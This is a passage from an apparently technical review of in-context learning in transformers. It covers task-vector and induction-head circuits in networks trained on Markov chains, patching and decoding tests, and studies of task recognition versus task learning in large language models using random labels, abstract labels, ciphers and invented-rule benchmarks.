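Finding out how a network computes its predictions requires looking inside it. The most detailed study of this kind examines the two-layer transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on ten-state Markov chains. Each layer has an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer gives each position in the sequence a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain and how far back they are. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms the result at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at that position, which later sublayers use as input.

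Circuit tracing identifies which connections between these parts a prediction depends on. Gibson and colleagues represented the network as a graph with 23 connections. They cut one connection at a time, replacing the vector it carried with that vector's average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. Then they cut all but the important connections at once and checked whether this preserved the predictions. They did this for networks that matched each of the four predictors described earlier. The circuits for transition retrieval and transition inference, the best strategy of each kind, are the most informative.

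### Retrieval through a task vector

In a network that uses transition retrieval, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, so each position holds a pair of neighbouring states. The first feed-forward layer turns this pair into a code. The second attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the sequence, which averages the codes into a task vector. The second feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. In symbols,

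$$\varphi_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n),$$

where λ is the code for a pair, φ is the task vector, and ψ is the decoding step.

In the earlier two-state example, one training chain repeats its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The context AAABBBBAAA contains nine pairs, seven repeats and two changes. Suppose the code is +1 for a repeat and −1 for a change. The average is then 5/9, or about 0.56, which indicates the first chain. The current state is A, so the decoder predicts another A with probability 0.9. For the shuffled context ABABAABABA, with one repeat and eight changes, the average is about −0.78, and the decoder predicts another A with probability 0.1.

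The first feed-forward layer is essential here. Without it, the code for a pair would be the sum of a term for the previous state and a term for the current state, and averaging these sums preserves only how often each state occurred. In both contexts, the first state is A in five of the nine pairs and B in four, and the counts are the same for the second state. Any additive code would therefore give both contexts the same task vector, even though they come from different chains.

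A code can also represent the evidence for many chains. If it lists the log-probability of the latest transition under each training chain, averaging the codes over all pairs gives each chain's log-likelihood divided by the number of pairs. These averages and the number of pairs are enough to compute the posterior. But this code needs one entry per chain, and the networks memorized up to about 256 chains with 64-dimensional vectors, so they must have used a more compact code.

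### General learning through an induction head

Transition inference starts in the same way, with a first attention layer that attends to the previous state. The second attention layer then does something different. It finds the positions whose preceding state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. Researchers call this two-step circuit an induction head. If μ is the current state, the estimated probability that the next state is τ is

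$$\hat P(\tau\mid\mu)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta[s_{j-1}=\mu]}\,[s_j=\tau]}{\sum_j e^{\beta[s_{j-1}=\mu]}}.$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and β controls how strongly the layer favours matches.

In AAABBBBAAA, the current state is A. Positions 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10 follow an A and contain A, A, B, A and A. With a large β, the layer averages only these five positions and estimates the probability of A as 0.80. With β at zero, it performs state inference by averaging all ten positions equally, which gives 0.60. A β of 2 gives 0.75. A later layer would have to supply the small correction needed to reach the generalizing predictor's estimate of 0.71.

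To check that this mechanism is sufficient, Gibson and colleagues built a simpler attention-only network with eight adjustable numbers, plus a set of weights for relative position. During training it moved from state inference to transition inference with the same abrupt drop in loss as the full transformer, mainly by increasing β and the attention to the previous position. In the full transformer, however, most of the information used for matching passed through the first feed-forward layer, which an induction head doesn't need.

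The two circuits share their first step but can be distinguished by their second attention layer, which attends mostly to matching positions in one circuit and across the whole sequence in the other. Gibson and colleagues measured both patterns throughout training and found that changes in attention coincided with the changes in strategy they had inferred from the networks' outputs.

### Three tests of the task vector

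Attention patterns show where information could come from, but not whether the prediction depends on it. The most direct test is patching, in which a researcher copies an internal vector from one run of the network into another. Gibson and colleagues ran a retrieval network on a sequence from one chain and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain and replaced the same layer's output with the saved vectors.

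After patching, the network predicted the next state using the donor sequence's transition table and the recipient sequence's current state. In the two-state example, if the donor sequence came from the repeating chain and the recipient's current state was B, the network would predict another B with probability 0.9. This shows that the task vector controls which chain the network uses, while the current state arrives by a separate route. Patching an induction head should instead make the recipient take over the donor's prediction for the next state, because the head's output already depends on the donor's current state.

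Patching also worked in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains. In these networks, predictions got worse when the researchers cut every connection outside the traced circuit, and restoring any single connection helped only a little. The networks apparently still relied on an averaged task vector, but also used connections outside the circuit. A similar patch in the first layer worked for state retrieval, whose circuit forms its task vector in that layer.

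The second test measured how much information the task vector carries about which chain is active. For 32 chains, the maximum is 5 bits, and the estimate rose toward it during training. The estimate was indirect because it relied on the assumptions that the second attention layer averages evenly and that the averages follow a Gaussian distribution. Gibson and colleagues left the network with 64 chains out of their main plot because its estimate fell late in training, which they attribute to the method. The result is also limited evidence about the network's strategy, since a vector that simply recorded the transition frequencies would also contain a lot of information about the chain.

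The third test addressed this ambiguity. Gibson and colleagues trained two linear decoders, which use only weighted sums of the task vector's entries. One was trained to identify the active chain and the other to recover the context's transition frequencies. Given the loss they used, the first decoder's best possible output is the posterior over chains. They also built an encoder for each purpose and compared the network's task vectors with both. For each purpose, a score of 0 means the task vectors were as good as the encoder built for that purpose, and 1 means they were as good as the encoder built for the other.

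The task vectors scored below 1 on identifying the chain as long as the number of chains was small enough for the size of the vector. They always scored above 1 on transition frequencies, so they were worse than vectors that had never been optimized for that purpose. This is good evidence that the task vector represents the posterior over training chains, at least when there are not too many. With more chains, neither kind of information stood out. A linear decoder can miss information stored in a more complicated form and find information that the network doesn't use.

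### A task vector that generalizes

Finding a task vector rather than an induction head does not show that a network is retrieving stored chains, because a network that averages pair codes can also handle chains it has not stored. In the two-state example, suppose that the code has four entries that record whether the pair was AA, AB, BA or BB. The average for AAABBBBAAA is then 4/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 3/9. If the current state is A, the decoder can divide 4/9 by 5/9, the total for pairs that start with A, to get a probability of 0.80 that the next state is also A. An induction head would give the same answer, but this circuit uses a task vector and has no matching step.

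This requires a wider vector. Two states need four entries, and ten states need about 100, one for each entry of the transition table. At about that width, as described earlier, the reduced network with only the retrieval circuit could generalize when trained on very many chains, but it retrieved when trained on few. Gibson and colleagues also trained full two-layer transformers whose second attention layer they forced to average evenly, which rules out an induction head. When the vectors had about 100 dimensions, these transformers again went through all four strategies, including transition inference.

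The type of circuit therefore doesn't show which strategy the network uses, and neither does the usual patching test. If the task vector held a table of transition frequencies, copying it into another sequence would also make the network predict by the donor's chain. The decoding test is more relevant, but it shows only what the vector contains, not which part the decoder uses.

A better test would patch between contexts that have the same posterior but different transition frequencies. In the two-state example, these could be two long contexts, one with 90% repeats and one with 70%. Both make it nearly certain which of the two training chains fits better, so a retrieval network should predict a repeat with probability 0.9 after receiving either task vector, whereas a network that reads frequencies from the vector should predict 0.9 after one and 0.7 after the other. The context with 70%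 repeats has to come from a held-out chain, so this is a held-out test applied to a single internal vector. The ordinary retrieval networks of Gibson and colleagues fail to predict new chains, which already points to the same answer as the decoding test.

### Task vectors in other synthetic settings

Networks form task vectors even when they aren't trained on a fixed list of tasks. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on six-dimensional regression, drawing a new weight vector for every prompt from a mixture of six Gaussian clouds. They saved an internal activation from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a query. The squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, so the activation carried much of what the network had learned about the task. Because each prompt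 had a new weight vector, the activation couldn't have been a pointer to one of a finite set of stored vectors. But the network could have stored the six cloud centres, so the result is compatible with both smoothed retrieval and general learning.

In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues found task vectors with only one input format, and adding a marker between each input and its label made the vectors disappear. In deeper networks, information about the task seemed to spread over several layers, and no single activation captured it well. These networks could still learn from examples, so failing to find a task vector is weak evidence about which strategy a network uses.

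Circuits that resemble an induction head can also support retrieval. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention networks on three tasks, each assigning random labels to the same 64 classes of item. The network received four labelled items and then a query from a class not among them. Because the labels were random, no general procedure could have worked out the query's label from the examples, which could help only by identifying which of the three tasks was active.

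Accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention pattern changed at each one. At first the network used only the query and was right 30–40% of the time. It then also used the labels in the context, without linking them to their items, and reached about 75%. Labels alone help because they can rule out an answer. In a simplified version with two tasks, no two items in a task shared a label, so a label that already appeared in the context could not be the query's. Minegishi and colleagues' formula for the chance of ruling out the wrong answer simplifies to 4/(K − 1) for K classes and four examples. In the last step, the first attention layer joined each item to its label, the second collected these pairs, and accuracy reached 100%. An induction head also begins by joining neighbouring tokens, but here the joining was part of recognizing a stored task.

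*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the context. This conjecture fits the averaging step in the retrieval circuit for Markov chains, but it doesn't distinguish retrieval from general learning, because both can start by averaging examples.

The closest parallel to the division between the two circuits comes from Yan and colleagues, whose networks could retrieve a few frequent tasks and also solve new ones. As described earlier, deleting activity along the frequent tasks' vectors mostly damaged performance on those tasks. Yan and colleagues also ran the reverse test by searching for a small set of directions, perpendicular to these vectors, that mattered for tasks outside the frequent set. On new tasks, suppressing activity along these directions erased 96% of the benefit of context for dice, 85%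 for regression and almost all of it for Markov chains. The loss on the frequent tasks was at most 4%, and suppressing the same number of random perpendicular directions had little effect on new tasks.

A general strategy would need directions outside the span of the task vectors because that span has too few dimensions. Three task vectors, after subtraction of their mean, span only a plane, so two numbers specify any mixture of them, whereas a six-sided die has five free probabilities. Yan and colleagues prove a version of this argument, showing that a network must move away from the span to predict new tasks accurately if those tasks vary in many more ways than the span allows. The proof doesn't explain why the other directions should be almost perpendicular to the span. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the suppression tests are stronger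 evidence than the angles.

Yan and colleagues make a similar division to Gibson and colleagues, but between two sets of directions within one network's activations rather than two circuits. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how the network computes its predictions for new tasks. The directions that matter for those tasks could hold the output of an induction head or a wide average of pair codes.

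Their last experiment shows that some tasks don't produce a stable task vector. They hid strings of balanced brackets, drawn from 16,796 possible strings, among random symbols and trained a transformer until its loss was nearly optimal. For Markov chains, the active chain and the latest state had explained nearly all the variation in the network's activations after a long context. For the brackets, the hidden string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation at positions where a bracket had to match a distant one. The network had instead encoded the entire series of brackets so far, which explained about 97% of the variation.

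## Task recognition and task learning in large language models

Researchers who study small networks choose the training tasks themselves, so they can list them, compute both reference predictors and draw new tasks that were not in the training data. They can do none of this for a language model trained on web text. A page of film reviews with star ratings contains a sentiment task, and a forum thread where people react to good and bad news arguably contains the same one, but nobody can say where one task ends and the next begins, or how often each occurs. Researchers therefore cannot compute the retrieval predictor, whose prior requires a list of tasks and their frequencies, or the generalizing predictor, which requires the distribution that the tasks came from.

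### New questions and new tasks

It is also hard to be sure that a language model's training data did not include a given task. The usual check looks for strings of words that the test shares with the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that this check can miss paraphrases and near-duplicates that keep the structure of the original problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review that covered 55 studies and found no detection method consistently reliable.

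Another check is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in, which should be very hard for a model that has not seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the hidden options in the new questions, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that the model saw the question in training.

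One problem with public test questions is that a model may have memorized them, and newly written questions avoid this. *CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with half a billion parameters memorized 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

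But new science questions still belong to an old task. In the regression experiments, they would correspond to new inputs for a stored vector, which a retrieval network handles well. A held-out task needs a new rule. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, argue that there is no straightforward way to define a novel task for a language model. One can search the training data for approximate matches, an approach they call brittle, or recast a known task in a form that the training data is unlikely to contain. Most substitutes for held-out tasks are recast versions of known tasks.

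### Random labels and abstract labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied classification in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They distinguished task recognition, in which a model identifies a known task and applies what it learned in pretraining, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. They separated the two by changing the labels in the prompt.

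| Setting | Labels on the examples | Ability it is meant to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | The correct ones, such as "positive" and "negative" | Both |
| Random | The usual words, assigned at random | Task recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently within a prompt | Task learning |

Random labels carry no information about which input goes with which label. The model can still see that the inputs are film reviews and that the answers are "positive" or "negative", and this may be enough to identify the task. Formally, a model that only recognizes tasks satisfies

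$$p\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big),$$

so its prediction would be the same if it saw the inputs and the labels in two separate lists. In the abstract setting, the prompt gave no description of the task, and a new random assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt prevented the model from relying on a prior association, such as "0" with negative.

Pan and colleagues used 16 datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and natural language inference or paraphrase detection. They tested GPT-3 at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA from 7 billion to 65 billion, and OPT from 350 million to 66 billion, with 8, 16 or 32 examples in the prompt.

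Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but the largest models with 32 examples did much better. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved but remained less accurate than with correct labels. The gains were smaller for inference between sentences, a harder task than sentiment.

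Task recognition and task learning don't correspond exactly to retrieval and general learning. The retrieval predictor identifies a stored task from the pairs of inputs and targets. In the two-slope example, these pairs are its only evidence, because the slopes −1 and +1 produce the same distribution of inputs and the same distribution of targets. Random targets would give a retrieval network no basis for choosing between the slopes, so Pan and colleagues would find no task recognition in a network that only retrieves. They would also count it as task learning if a language model used the pairs to choose between two stored versions of a task.

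The flat result for random labels is also ambiguous. A model that learns more from its examples should perform worse when their labels are random, so recognition could have improved with model size while the harm from random labels grew and offset the gain.

### Two follow-ups from 2024

Two studies from 2024 examined how the abilities interact, using models that are now old. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities during pretraining. They tested 16 intermediate checkpoints and the final one from models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using random labels and abstract labels. They recorded competition whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell between checkpoints, each by more than one percentage point.

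Competition occurred in every model, and in some more than half the time. This is limited evidence that the abilities compete, because two unrelated scores that fluctuate would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to be worse at in-context learning by the end, with a correlation of −0.591, but the study covered at most eleven models, too few to rule out chance. Wang, Tang and colleagues also combined the predictions of the checkpoint best at recognition with those of the checkpoint best at learning. Two small models combined this way beat a single model with more than twice their parameters, which supports the idea that the abilities peak at different times.

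Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, classified prompts by whether the model recognizes the task and whether the prompt contains an example similar to the query. To measure recognition in a prompt that lists countries and their capitals, they translated the model's activations at a label such as "Berlin" into a ranking of words and checked how high "capital" ranked. In their example, it reached first place in the 17th layer, but fell far down the ranking when they replaced the city names with "foo" and "bar". The method needs a single word that names the task, so it could miss recognition of tasks without one.

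They tested eight models of up to 40 billion parameters and found different behaviour in each of the four cases:

| | Similar example in the prompt | No similar example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task recognized | The model uses both its stored knowledge and the example's label | The model relies on stored knowledge, and examples after the first add little |
| Task not recognized | The model copies the label of the similar example | The model fails and tends to repeat the first example's label |

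Copying makes results with abstract labels harder to interpret. A model that finds the most similar review in the prompt and repeats its label will do better with more examples, since a close match becomes more likely. It would seem to learn the mapping without inferring that "0" means negative.

### Task vectors and attention heads

Researchers have also looked for the two abilities inside pretrained models. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) began this work by extracting a "task vector" from a model's activations, or from the outputs of some of its attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), while it processed a prompt with examples. When they added the vector while the model processed a prompt without examples, its predictions came close to those it makes with examples. Like the patching tests on Markov chains, these experiments don't show whether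 the vector points to a stored solution or summarizes the examples.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, attributed the two abilities to different attention heads. Their recognition score measures how far a head's output points toward the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", rather than other words. Their learning score measures how much the head favours the correct label over the wrong ones. In Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, different heads scored highest on the two measures, and disabling heads affected the two abilities separately.

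Induction heads, which belonged to the general strategy in the Markov chain networks, were mostly recognition heads here. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, as a random selection of heads would. This probably doesn't contradict the Markov chain results, because Yang, Cho and Inoue define recognition as finding the possible labels. A head can do that by copying labels from earlier examples, without retrieving a stored solution. Their learning heads are equally ambiguous, since a head could favour the correct label because the model learned in pretraining that "great" is a positive word.

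### Newer tests with ciphers and invented rules

Fang and colleagues changed the inputs instead of the labels. They replaced a share of the words in each prompt according to a random code, so that "school" might become "apple" every time it occurred. As a control, they replaced the same words with a different random word at each occurrence, which left no code to learn. They swapped words only with others of similar frequency. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the model gained from the code's consistency.

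With 20 examples, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with the consistent code in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B on product reviews, the advantage tended to grow with the number of examples:

| Examples | Consistent code | Random replacement | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 67.8% | 63.1% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 67.6% | 61.8% | 5.8 |
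| 20 | 72.3% | 64.7% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 82.6% | 72.5% | 10.1 |

The models must have used the prompt to gain this advantage, because a randomly generated code cannot have been in the training data. But they could have done so without deciphering the code. If "today" always replaces "love", a model can learn that "today" goes with positive labels without recovering the original word. Fang and colleagues also favoured examples that contained the query's replaced words, which would help this shortcut. They found signs of deciphering in Llama's internal word rankings, where the replacement words gradually overtook the originals, but described this evidence as weak.

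Unlike accuracy with abstract labels, the advantage did not grow with model size, and was about the same in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. So whether larger models are better at task learning may depend on the kind of task.

Tests of stronger models have mostly used invented rules. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 long contexts written by experts, with fictional legal systems, new programming languages, altered scientific definitions and similar material, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1%, which shows that the answers were not already in the weights.

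These scores are for models from 2025, and the scoring understates what the models can do. To solve a task, a model must meet every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Most of the tasks also state the rule outright, so they test whether a model can apply a new rule, not whether it can infer one. The tasks closest to regression are the 199 in which the model must find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. Models averaged about 12% on these, and GPT-5.1 scored 18.1%.

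Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave written descriptions of invented languages to models including GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama. The languages' rules conflict with common patterns in ordinary text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence that language models can do more than reproduce familiar word sequences. The prompts contained no sample outputs, so the study provides little evidence about learning from examples.

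Pan and colleagues' finding that a language model can use a mapping unlikely to have appeared in its training data has therefore held up on newer models and with different methods. The evidence for a flat trend in task recognition and a steep one in task learning still comes from models released between 2020 and 2023, and the evidence that the two compete comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters. The older tests also took the model's next word as its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so they could write that "0" seems to mean negative and then apply that rule. Accuracy with abstract labels would then measure something different than it did in GPT-3.

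### Whether a new mapping is a new task

Abstract labels may not be new to a model, since web text contains many answer keys, map legends and product codes in which an arbitrary symbol stands for a category. A model may have learned this general pattern, in which case it only has to recognize a familiar kind of task and fill in the symbols. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such a mechanism "could be considered an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

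The objection is strong for tasks with two classes. A model that can already sort reviews by sentiment needs only one bit from the context, which symbol means positive. It could store both versions of the task and pick one, as the retrieval predictor picks between two slopes. Six classes allow 720 assignments of symbols to classes, still fewer than the number of vectors in many regression experiments.

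Wang and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar functions also support the objection. As described earlier, their small models could use unseen labels only after training on varied ones, and only when the rule behind the labels was familiar. Wang and colleagues then gave Llama-3-8B a task with an unfamiliar rule, in which a random linear function of a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) determined which of ten labels the word received. The model scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt instead repeated the same ten words with their labels, so that it could look up the answer.

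Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on the ten-label task, and it succeeded. They take this as evidence that Llama failed because the task was unfamiliar, not because it was too hard. That is plausible, but training on many such tasks also teaches a model what kind of rule to expect. A learner new to the task has to consider many more rules and so needs more examples, however good it is.

A simpler test supports the same conclusion. The examples in the prompt paired each word with its antonym or translation spelled backwards. Llama-3-8B tended to spell the query word itself backwards, which is a more common task but contradicts the examples.

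The best reply is that the objection is too broad if it covers every procedure learned in training. By that standard, a network that runs ridge regression on a new vector would merely be recognizing a regression problem, because it learned the procedure from earlier regression tasks. Retrieval, by contrast, requires a stored solution for each task. A code that matches 30 words with 30 replacements can take 30! forms, or about 10³², and identifying one takes about 108 bits. No model could store a solution for each, so it has to construct from the prompt whatever part of the code it uses.

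This reply shows only that models can learn new tasks from a familiar family. Substituting one word for another is a familiar operation even when the particular code is new. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) accordingly treats the ability to learn a new task as dependent on how the task relates to those in training. The objection is probably right about two-class tasks with abstract labels, but it fails for codes that have too many possible forms for a model to store.

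A more decisive experiment on current models would vary the labels and the rule separately, using familiar and unfamiliar versions of each. The rules would need to have too many variants for a model to memorize, and no example in the prompt could be close enough to the query for the model to copy its answer. A model that only attaches new symbols to known categories should fail on every unfamiliar rule, even with familiar labels, while a model that can learn the rule should improve with more examples under either kind of label.
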